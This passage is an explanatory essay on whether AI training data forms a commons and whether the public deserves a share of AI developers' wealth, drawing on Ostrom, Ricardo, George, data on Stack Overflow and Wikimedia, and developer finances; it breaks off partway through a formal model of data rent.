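# Training data as a commons and the public's claim on AI wealth

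## What AI models are trained on and who earns the money

Training data is the text, images, code, recordings and usage records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Very many people made it, most of them for some other purpose, such as reporting the news, selling a novel or arguing on a forum. A few firms, the AI developers, collect it, train general models on it and sell access to them. In November 2026 investors valued two of these firms, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), at more than a trillion dollars each. Most of the people whose work was used to train the models have received nothing from the sales.

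Some politicians, researchers and even developers think the public should get a share of the money AI earns. Their reasoning resembles a much older argument about land. Whether it works for AI depends partly on how developers make models, what goes into them, and who currently gets the money.

### How developers make and sell a model

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of how language models are trained. It documents six models that a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released together with their training data and code. Commercial developers publish much less, so the paper's figures are a guide to the method and scale of training, not to the exact contents of ChatGPT or Claude.

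Training data starts with public web pages, which programs called crawlers copy in bulk. Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and makes its copies available to anyone. Developers filter out spam and duplicates, then add books, code, scientific papers and any data they have bought or generated.

In pre-training, the next stage, software cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. The model is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This repeats trillions of times. The K2 Team pre-trained four of its models on the same 22 trillion tokens. A token is usually estimated at three-quarters of a word,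 so that is about 16 trillion words, which would take a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute some 125,000 years. Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing. The K2 Team then continued training on roughly 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, such as long documents and records of AI agents at work.

After pre-training, a model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further. In one method, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict those marks, and the developer adjusts the main model toward answers that would score well. Another method uses tasks with checkable answers, such as sums or code that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes.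 The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its largest model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged them into one. In this second method, the model produces much of its own practice material, so part of what it learns does not come directly from human writing. But a person or another model still has to set the tasks, and the model can't make progress on them without what it learned in pre-training.

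Developers sell access to their models by subscription or at a price per token. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from per-token sales and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August it was on track to earn $1 billion a year from them, and it now gets most of its revenue from business customers, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

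Data is one of at least five inputs to an AI model. The others are chips, the energy to run them, researchers, and algorithms, meaning the methods by which a model learns and computes. *K2-Horizon* shows how much algorithms can matter. It describes two models that learned from the same data. One uses only part of its network for each token, about a seventh as many adjustable numbers as the other uses, so it needs far less computing, yet it performs nearly as well. Because the inputs only work in combination, it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed.

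### Five kinds of training data

"Training data" covers material whose makers and legal status differ widely, and treating it all as one thing leads to mistakes about who owes what to whom. It falls roughly into five kinds.

1. Governed shared projects. Wikipedia is the standard example, and many open-source software projects belong here too. A community makes the thing, maintains it, and has rules about who may change it. Its licences let others reuse the work, often on conditions such as giving credit.
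2. Public-domain works. These are works on which copyright has run out or never existed: old novels, statutes, many government documents. Anyone may copy them and nobody can charge for permission.
3. Copyrighted works found online or in books. News articles, blogs, recent novels, photographs and illustrations all have an owner, whether or not the owner put them on an open web page. In their survey of the field, Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, pointed to one widely used collection with over 100 gigabytes of books and another with five billion pairs of images and captions. Lawsuits over the use of public data were already under way against the makers of several image and code generators.
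4. User posts and usage records. People write comments and reviews on platforms that a company owns, and they also leave traces they hardly think of as work, such as clicks, votes and conversations with a chatbot. The traces can be as useful as the posts. OpenAI chose web pages for the dataset behind its early GPT models by looking at how Reddit users had voted on the links, so millions of small judgements did an editor's job for free.
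5. Data bought or made to order. Developers pay publishers for archives, and pay people to write sample answers or rate the model's. They also use synthetic data, which is material that another model generated or rewrote. The K2 Team's pre-training data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

These categories overlap. A Reddit comment is a user post and normally also a copyrighted work. Synthetic data is harder to classify, because the developer made it and paid for it, but used a model that had itself learned from human writing. One could say that the human contribution is still present indirectly, or that it shrinks with each generation. How much this matters depends on how much synthetic data developers use, and they have a reason to use a lot: Huang and Siddarth cited an estimate that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026.

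### Revenue, profit and valuation

People discussing AI wealth often confuse revenue, profit, and valuation. Revenue is what customers pay in a given period, and profit is what remains after costs. Valuation is what the whole company would cost at the price investors now pay per share, and it depends mostly on the profits they expect in later years. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have high revenue, little or no profit, and very high valuations.

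Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It blamed the loss on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching staff donations. In the previous quarter it had made an operating profit of $974 million, its only one in seven quarters. Its third-quarter margin was 15% excluding share-based pay and the donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

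Anthropic is also reported to have had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but very little of that is money it spent. Investors hold notes that convert into shares, and as the company's valuation rose, so did the amount it owed them on paper. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, traced $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year to the resulting accounting charge. The net loss doesn't show that there is nothing to share, since most of it came from the company's growing value.

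OpenAI is still a private company, and its figures reach the public through leaks and briefings. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that it took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost 50% more than in the one before, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gave the operating loss as $13.5 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out items such as pay in shares, which may explain the gap. Growth has also stalled, with revenue running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Comparing the two companies' revenues makes Anthropic's look somewhat larger than it should, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of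 them.

Anthropic sold its first public shares on November 19 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its value reached $2.01 trillion by noon and was about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The closing value was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in a funding round the same month, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). These valuations are forecasts rather than cash, which is why Anthropic's could fall by about a quarter of a trillion dollars in an afternoon. Divided among the 8.2 billion people alive, Anthropic's entire closing value would come to a single payment of only about $213 per person.

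To a large extent, the money now goes to the firms that supply the computing. Computing took more than half of the $34.5 billion Anthropic spent in the first nine months of 2026. The company has committed to about $895 billion of further spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure and about half of it due by the end of 2030. Deutscher put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. Much of this spending goes to cloud companies and, through them, to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which is worth $3.6 trillion. Employees and early investors gain through their shares. Customers also gain a little, since price cuts and discounts held Anthropic's revenue back by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

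A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing from either developer over those nine months. People want to share an AI windfall, meaning profits far above what was needed to attract the investment. Neither firm has made such profits yet, though investors are betting that both will.

### From land to data

Thomas Paine made a classic version of the argument in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, so a person who fenced and farmed land owned the improvements but owed the community rent for the land itself. He proposed collecting this rent through an inheritance tax and using a national fund to pay every person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Henry George, an American journalist, took this further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). A city plot grows valuable because other people build a city around it, so George wanted the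 state to tax away that value but not tax wages or buildings.

People began applying the idea to data in the late 2010s. In 2018 a group that included the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed that technology firms treat data as labour and pay the people who supply it. The next year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend". These firms then earned most of their money from advertising, so the debate was about search histories and social media posts more than novels and encyclopaedias. By 2021 some researchers had given up on pricing each person's contribution and preferred to tax firms that depend heavily on data to fund public goods.

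The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 widened the question to nearly everything people had put online. A few months later, Huang and Siddarth asked whether developers owed anything to the shared resources they drew on, or to the people who had built them, but left the question open. Senator Bernie Sanders gave an answer in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he announced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to give half of their stock to a public fund, arguing that "A.I. is built on our collective intelligence".

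### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the case for a public share has four steps, and each can fail separately.

1. Training data is shared human output, something close to a commons (a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules). The next section, on whether training data is a commons, tests this.
2. The profits from AI depend on that data. The sections on the argument from contribution and on data dividends test how far they do, and whether anyone can measure it.
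3. Part of the profits is economic rent, that is, income above what was needed to bring a resource or an investment into use. The section on economic rent tests this.
4. The public may therefore take a share. The sections on common ownership and on contribution test the moral claim, and those on data dividends, data trusts, taxes and public shareholding deal with how to collect and who would get what.

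Sanders argues that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." This reasoning leaves out whether AI developers earn economic rent from the data, which could affect the strength of the public's claim. Novelists learn from other people's novels without paying a levy, so drawing on shared material does not obviously create a debt. A developer could depend completely on public text and still earn no rent if rivals with the same text force its prices down to cost. If a developer does earn rent, it might come from scarce chips or a lead in research and have little to do with the data. A government could still have good reason to tax that rent, but it would need a different justification from the one Sanders gives.

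## Whether training data is a commons

People who call training data a commons often mean only that many people made it and anyone can access it online, not that a community governs it. Huang and Siddarth include Reddit discussions and *The Guardian*'s journalism in the "digital commons" alongside Wikipedia, though Reddit is a company's platform and *The Guardian* holds copyright in its articles. This matters for any claim on AI profits because a community that governs a resource can set terms for its use, while strangers whose work is on open web pages have no way to do that as a group.

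### Two tests for a good

Economists sort goods by asking whether a supplier can keep people out at reasonable cost, and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good, e.g. a loaf of bread | Club good, e.g. a subscription news archive |
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource, e.g. a fishery | Public good, e.g. a lighthouse |

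Text on an open web page is close to a public good, since training a model on a forum post leaves the post available for others to use. If the forum's owner puts the post behind a login, it becomes a club good.

"Commons" and "open access" are missing from the table because they describe who makes the rules. A village can run a fishery as a commons, a state can own it, or a company can buy it. If nobody governs it and anyone may fish, it is open access.

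### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people will ruin a shared pasture even when they can all see it happening. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 100 but does 300 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 30, so adding a cow leaves the owner 70 better off. But if all ten add a cow, each earns 100 and loses 300. Hardin thought the solution was private ownership or state control.

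Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases where neither had been necessary. Villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, had shared alpine meadows for centuries under a rule, written down in 1517, that nobody could send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. What Hardin had described was open access, and Hardin later conceded that the title should have said "unmanaged commons". Ostrom found eight features that long-lived commons tended to share:

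1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they put in.
3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect.
4. Monitoring, by the users or by people answerable to them.
5. Sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities that let the users organise themselves.
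8. For large systems, smaller units nested inside bigger ones.

Ostrom and Charlotte Hess extended the approach to information in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). They distinguished ideas from the artifacts that carry them, such as books and files, and from the facilities that store those artifacts, such as libraries and servers. Heavy use can exhaust a server's capacity but not an idea. The law professors Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg developed this work further in *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014). A knowledge commons needs rules that keep people contributing as well as rules about use, because somebody has to write an encyclopaedia, whereas grass grows whether or not the herders cooperate.

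Huang and Siddarth define a commons as a common-pool resource, which is depleted by use, but a page later they describe digital goods as not depleted by use. If copying takes nothing away, Hardin's tragedy of the commons can't happen to the text itself. It could still happen to the servers, or to people's willingness to write more.

### Sorting the five kinds of training data

| Kind of data | Can anyone keep a developer out? | Who sets the terms? | Result |
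|---|---|---|---|
| Governed shared projects | Hardly; the licence permits copying | The community | Commons |
| Public-domain works | Not by copyright, though someone may control the only good scan | Nobody | Open access |
| Copyrighted works | In law often, in practice only with paywalls or blocking | The owner | Private property |
| User posts and usage records | Posts with some effort, chat logs completely | Mostly the platform | Private control |
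| Data bought or made to order | Yes | The developer or seller | Private property |

Only the first row is a commons in Ostrom's sense. Even the second is less open than it looks, because companies claim exclusive rights to train AI on some digitised public-domain books. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice. In Hess and Ostrom's terms, the artifact is restricted even though the idea it contains is free.

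The private rows have the reverse of Hardin's problem. In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Michael Heller noticed that many Moscow shops stood empty while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies each held some right over a shop, such as the right to sell or occupy it, and any of them could block its use. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), Heller argued that too many owners can waste a resource, just as too few rules can. A collection of five billion captioned images could easily be wasted this way. If each image needed separate permission, and each permission took a dollar's worth of staff time, the paperwork alone would cost $5 billion, not counting any payment to artists. Anthropic could pay that from one quarter's revenue, but a university could not afford it.

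It is less clear how often this happens. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg expected patents to hold back biomedical research in the same way, but when John Walsh and colleagues surveyed American scientists in the 2000s, almost none had dropped a project because of a patent. Some had ignored the patents, roughly as AI developers did with copyright.

### Wikipedia and a web crawl against the eight principles

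Common Crawl's archive is the obvious general crawl to compare with Wikipedia, because so many developers start from it.

| Principle | Wikipedia | Common Crawl's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Partly: rules on who may edit, almost none on who may copy | No: anyone may download it |
| Fit, and taking matched to giving | Partly: each language edition adapts its rules, but copiers owe only credit and a matching licence | No |
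| A say in the rules | Yes, for editors | No: the people who wrote the pages have no vote |
| Monitoring | Yes: public edit histories, which volunteers patrol | No: nobody tracks what downloaders do |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes: warnings, temporary blocks, bans | No |
| Settling disputes | Yes: talk pages, elected arbitrators | Barely: removal requests or a lawsuit |
| Freedom to organise | Mostly, though China blocks the site | Not applicable: there is no community |
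| Nested units | Yes: topic groups, language editions, a foundation | Barely: each site can exclude the crawler |

Wikipedia meets most of the criteria for a commons, while Common Crawl meets nearly none. Common Crawl honors site owners' requests not to be crawled, but only for future crawls. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found about 353,000 sites in an image collection built from Common Crawl's archive whose instructions to crawlers named Common Crawl's crawler, probably because many owners had objected after it had already copied their pages.

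Wikipedia scores well almost entirely because of its rules about writing. An AI developer that copies the whole site never has to deal with the arbitrators or the patrols, so Wikipedia is a commons for its editors and close to open access for everybody else. A commons belongs to its members, so if Wikipedia's status as a commons creates a claim on AI profits, that claim belongs first to its contributors. Justifying a payment to the general public would require a further argument.

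### The will to contribute

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, provides the best evidence that AI use can reduce contributions to a shared source. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts there with posts on four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The data covered the 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and the 25 weeks after it. Relative to the other sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% after the release, and by about 25% by the end of the period. The true effect is probably larger, because ChatGPT must have drawn some people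 away from the comparison sites too. Experts cut back about as much as novices, and the votes that posts received barely changed, so the decline wasn't limited to low-quality posts.

Stack Overflow's decline has since steepened, from 1,336,266 questions in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI isn't the only cause. Monthly questions peaked in March 2014, long before ChatGPT, and newcomers had complained for years about hostile moderation. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that the site's moderators went on strike in 2023. The strike began after the period del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied, so it can't explain the 25% decline they found. But nobody has run a similar comparison for the later, much larger fall, so AI's share of it is a matter of judgement.

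In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined mainly in topics on which Stack Overflow already had plenty of material, where a model trained on that material should do best. If these percentages held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell from roughly 15,000 a month in 2022 to under 2,000 in December 2025, because the total shrank. The paper's conclusion that harder knowledge "persists" holds only for its share of questions.

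*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a similar drop on Stack Overflow but none on Reddit, even in forums on the same topics. People may go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less well.

It's also possible that the reasoning has only moved. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests that programmers now work through the same problems in private chats and internal company pages. This may only benefit the programmers, who get answers in seconds and without rudeness. The commons still loses, because other people can't read the exchanges and the AI developer keeps the records. This comes close to enclosure, the placing of a shared resource under private control, though nobody has closed off anything that was already shared.

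Wikipedia is under the same pressure, but less of it. Search engines used its content and sent readers back, some of whom became editors or donors. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, describe that exchange as breaking down. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that Google's AI summaries reduce search visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. The proportion lost is modest. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that a University of Washington paper put it at about 5% of search referrals, a measure that Google disputes. Total visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, but a writer in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, thinks AI only sped up a shift among younger people away from reading articles at all. These figures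 all cover readers. Losing editors would hurt Wikipedia more, but there is much less evidence of that.

### The cost of hosting

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, has a problem much closer to Hardin's pasture. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported that the bandwidth the foundation used for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting material for AI. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but crawlers read everything, including obscure articles that cost more to serve because they have to come from a core data centre.

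According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), Wikimedia reported in October 2026 that AI agents it linked to OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its platforms, and it suspected that the agents had contributed to a partial failure of one of its query services in May.

Wikimedia may have caused some of the cost itself. HaeB, a member of the Signpost's team, pointed out in a reply to Mueller and colleagues that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to fetch them one by one. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape text that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, presumably because it's easier to use one tool for the whole web. Wikimedia has since asked bots fetching media to open at most two connections at a time and stay under 25 megabits per second.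 This is the closest thing it has to Törbel's rule about cows, and it is strict enough that copying all the text and media behind the articles, 775 terabytes according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, would take nearly eight years.

### Openness

Site owners who dislike AI training can ask crawlers to stay out, usually through robots.txt, a plain text file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. Across the full collections, the share of text from sites that completely barred at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. For the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to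 between 20% and 33% in a year, and for large news sites it rose to nearly 45%.

A restriction counts in these figures even if it bars only one crawler, so they overstate what any single developer lost. Owners of the largest sites in one collection barred OpenAI from 26% of the text, Google's AI crawler from 10% and Meta's from 4%. They also barred Common Crawl from 13% and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, from 3%.

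Blocking has since spread, especially among news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 23% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in September 2023 and nearly 60% did in May 2025. The share stayed under 10% among misinformation sites, so a developer that respects robots.txt files gets a worse mix of news. Across the top million websites, only 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Two 2026 counts of the most popular sites, both by firms that sell scraping tools, disagree. Andrews, in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, put the share closed to AI crawlers at nearly 40%, while Thunderbit (2026) found that 20% blocked at least one. Growth may be slowing. *AI Crawler Access for AEO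 and GEO* (2026) cites a study that found a surge and then a slower rise, along with a few sites that now invite AI crawlers.

A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler is only partly closed, because its readers still have access. The blocking may not hurt AI developers much. At a workshop on AI opt-outs held by the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, some participants worried about the shrinking supply of data, but at least one AI vendor seemed less concerned. Developers that crawled the web before 2023 also still have their copies. Blocking harms archives, researchers and newcomers more, though they had no part in the dispute.

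### Freedom to train or a duty to give back

People who agree that Wikipedia is a commons draw opposite conclusions from that. Many open-knowledge advocates infer that anyone may train on it. HaeB quoted the Wikimedia Foundation's principles, which support the right to copy its content "regardless of motivation or purpose", and noted that they make no exception for AI. The right also protects the editors, who can copy everything and leave if the foundation misbehaves. In 2019 Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, the non-profit that wrote the licences Wikipedia uses, argued that even training facial recognition on openly licensed photographs was fair use and so needed no permission under American copyright law.

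Others infer that AI developers owe the commons a debt. Noroozian and colleagues, who are researchers and people who work for open collections, ask whether the hosts of those collections are in effect subsidising AI developers. They prefer the term "commoning", the continuing work of making and looking after shared things, and want developers to respect the community's norms as well as its licences. *Mining the commons* argues that a few rich firms are turning volunteers' labour into private models worth billions. It also raises the concern that Wikimedia's paid-access deals with those firms look a lot like enclosure.

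What developers owe depends on whether "commons" refers to the stock of text or to the arrangement that keeps producing it. On the first reading, copying harms nobody and a fee would only make knowledge less free. On the second, Ostrom's rule about matching what people take to what they put in applies, and a developer that takes everything and gives nothing is breaking it. The second reading fits Ostrom better, and the evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikimedia's servers suggests that the arrangement can deteriorate. But it supports a fairly small claim. If the duty is to keep the source going, developers owe the cost of servers, moderation and whatever it takes to keep people writing. That amount has little to do with how profitable the models are, and it could not justify a claim to half of Anthropic's stock.

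### Attempts at rules of reciprocity

Huang and Siddarth made three proposals in 2023. The first was a consortium to monitor AI's effects on shared information, audit models and set standards. Member firms or, failing that, taxes would fund it, and AI companies would not set its standards alone. The second was a norm or rule that developers contribute good datasets to the commons, including records of how people use their models. The third was to give people who supply feedback or expert data a stake in the model or a vote on how it is run.

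The first two would supply some of the monitoring and giving back that a web crawl lacks. The last involves a clearer exchange, but it rewards only people who supply new data, so somebody who answered 500 questions on Stack Overflow in 2012 would get nothing for them.

A more modest approach is to let sites attach conditions. Noroozian and colleagues note that Creative Commons licences can't easily do this, since they don't distinguish between purposes and were meant to spread work. In June 2025 Creative Commons therefore proposed "CC signals", machine-readable requests that the steward of a collection could attach to it. With every signal, the steward asks AI developers for credit. Depending on the version, the steward may also ask them to support the collection with money or in kind, to support the wider commons, or to keep the resulting AI system open. Cloudflare, which handles traffic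 for a large share of websites, has a simpler scheme. Site owners can state in robots.txt whether they accept use for search, for AI answers and for AI training, but they can't ask for something in return.

Neither scheme has much force on its own. A site owner can see from server logs whether a crawler ignored robots.txt, but can't see whether a developer later trained on a copy from somewhere else, or whether the developer's contribution was fair. The villagers Ostrom studied, by contrast, could monitor each other's grazing by counting cows. Until developers disclose what they train on, compliance with a signal depends on their goodwill.

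## Economic rent and where it arises in AI

Economic rent is income above what was needed to bring a resource into use. Only part of what a tenant pays for a flat is economic rent, because some of it covers the cost of building and maintaining the flat. The extra that the tenant pays to be near a station is usually economic rent. In principle, a government could take the economic rent from AI and the same models would still be built, but if it took much more, some of them would not be.

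### Ricardo's three plots

The English economist David Ricardo argued in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) that the high price of bread drove up the rent farmers paid. Many people at the time blamed landlords for making bread expensive by charging farmers too much.

Suppose three plots each cost 60 a year to farm, including wages, seed and an ordinary profit for the farmer. Because the soil differs, their harvests sell for 100, 80 and 60. A fourth plot's harvest would sell for only 40, so nobody farms it.

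| Plot | Harvest sells for | Rent | Harvest if grain prices rise by half | Rent then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 40 | 150 | 90 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 120 | 60 |
| Worst in use | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Unfarmed at first | 40 | none | 60 | 0 |

Farmers compete for the good plots. Anyone on the worst plot would pay up to 40 to move to the best one, so its landlord can charge 40. If grain prices then rise by half, the fourth plot becomes just worth farming, and the landlords collect 180 in total rent instead of 60, although they have done nothing. Expensive grain causes high rents, and abolishing rent would not make bread cheaper, because the price still has to cover the cost of farming the worst plot in use.

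### What George added

George wrote mostly about location rather than soil, which had been Ricardo's main concern. *Progress and Poverty* describes a settler on an endless plain where every acre is as good as the next, so land earns no rent. Other families settle nearby, then a blacksmith and a shopkeeper arrive, and the settlement eventually becomes a city. The first settler's land is no more fertile than before, but it is now worth a fortune because of what other people built around it.

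George also stressed that the supply of land is fixed, so it doesn't grow when rents rise or shrink when they are taxed. He used this to explain why poverty persisted in the richest cities. Suppose a new machine halves the cost of farming in Ricardo's example to 30 while grain prices stay the same. Farmers still compete for the plots, so rents rise to 70, 50 and 30, and the landlords get the entire saving. George overstated how far this would go, since wages in industrial countries rose a great deal over the next century. But the mechanism is relevant to AI because the gains from a technology can go to the owners of something scarce that everyone needs, whether or not they invented anything.

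### Incomes that look like rent

Several kinds of income can look the same in a company's accounts:

- Land rent comes from a resource that nobody made and nobody can make more of.
- Monopoly rent comes from keeping rivals out. A patent, an exclusive contract or control of an essential input can all do this, and the rent ends if rivals get in.
- Quasi-rent looks like rent after the event, but investors needed to expect it before they would take the risk.
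- A normal return is what investors need, adjusted for risk, before they will invest at all. It isn't rent.

Quasi-rent is the hardest to distinguish from true rent. Suppose training a model costs 100 and has a one-in-four chance of producing something that earns 400. A successful developer seems to have made 300 in rent. But the average payoff was 100, which just covers the cost, so nobody would have tried for less than 400. If a government took half of the winner's 300, the average payoff on the next attempt would drop to 62.5 and investors would stay away. If success paid 1,000, 600 of that would be rent. It's hard to tell these cases apart afterwards, because the failures have usually disappeared and nobody knows what odds the investors thought they faced.

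### Whether data is like land

| Test | Land | Text on the open web | Chat logs and similar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the supply fixed? | Yes | Past text yes, new text no | No, it grows with use |
| Can one holder keep others out? | Yes | Not easily | Yes |
| Did other people create the value? | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since the firm runs the service |
| Can anyone separate it from improvements? | Roughly, by comparing empty plots | Hardly | Hardly |

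The stock of past text is as fixed as land, since nobody can add to the forum posts of 2015. But a fixed supply makes land expensive only because one person's use interferes with another's, and many developers can train on the same post. The supply of new text can also change, as the fall in Stack Overflow questions showed, and developers can generate some training text themselves. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cited an estimate that about 70% of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic.

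The analogy works best on the third test, though not perfectly. The people around George's city plot raised its value without making it, but the people who wrote the training data made the data itself. George would have counted their writing as a product of labour, like a house, rather than land. That could give them a stronger claim than the neighbours have, but it would be a claim to payment for work, not to rent.

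*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) bears on the fourth test, with an experiment that at first seems to isolate what data contributes. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Six years of better data cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were almost independent.

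But much of what improved between the 2019 and 2025 collections was the crawling, extraction and filtering. In George's terms, these are engineers' improvements to the land, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the raw text. Patel and Han also used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per model, millions of times fewer than a leading developer uses. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

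### Why free data yields no lasting rent

Suppose customers would pay 100 for an AI model, and building one costs 50, including a normal return. Two developers can each build one from the same freely available text. If the first charges 100, the second can take all the customers by charging 90. The first then charges 80, and so on until the price is close to 50. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Neither developer keeps any rent, and customers get something worth 100 for about 50.

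The text may have been essential to both models, but it leads to cheap AI rather than profit. Engineers similarly depend on Pythagoras's theorem, but none earns a premium from it because their competitors know it too.

Now suppose only one developer has the data. It can charge just under 100 and keep nearly 50. If the data belongs to a publisher instead, and the publisher sells exclusive access to the highest bidder, the developers will bid up to 50 for it and the publisher will get the rent. The winning developer then earns an ordinary profit, like Ricardo's tenant farmer on excellent land.

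Openly available data yields no lasting rent to the developers that use it unless something else is scarce. If competition works, the public already gets the value of the open web through low prices. The result may still be unfair, since a consulting firm that uses AI all day gains far more than a retired novelist whose books helped to train it. But the developer would have no lasting rent from the data with which to pay the novelist.

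Open data can also become scarce. If sites block new crawlers, a developer that copied them in 2022 has data a newcomer can't get, and may earn rent on text that was free at the time.

### A formal model of data rent

In an early draft, Mohades and Savona (2026), in *Data Rent and Surplus Value in the Digital Economy*, adapt Karl Marx's version of Ricardo's theory to data. In Marx's scheme, the value of a product consists of the materials and machinery used up, the wages paid (*v*), and a surplus that workers create beyond their wages. Mohades and Savona assume that data raises the ratio of surplus to wages, which they call σ:

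σ(D) = σ₀ + βD^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

Here *D* is the firm's stock of data, σ₀ is the ratio when the firm has no data, and β is the strength of the effect. Because γ is below 1, each addition to the stock helps less than the one before.

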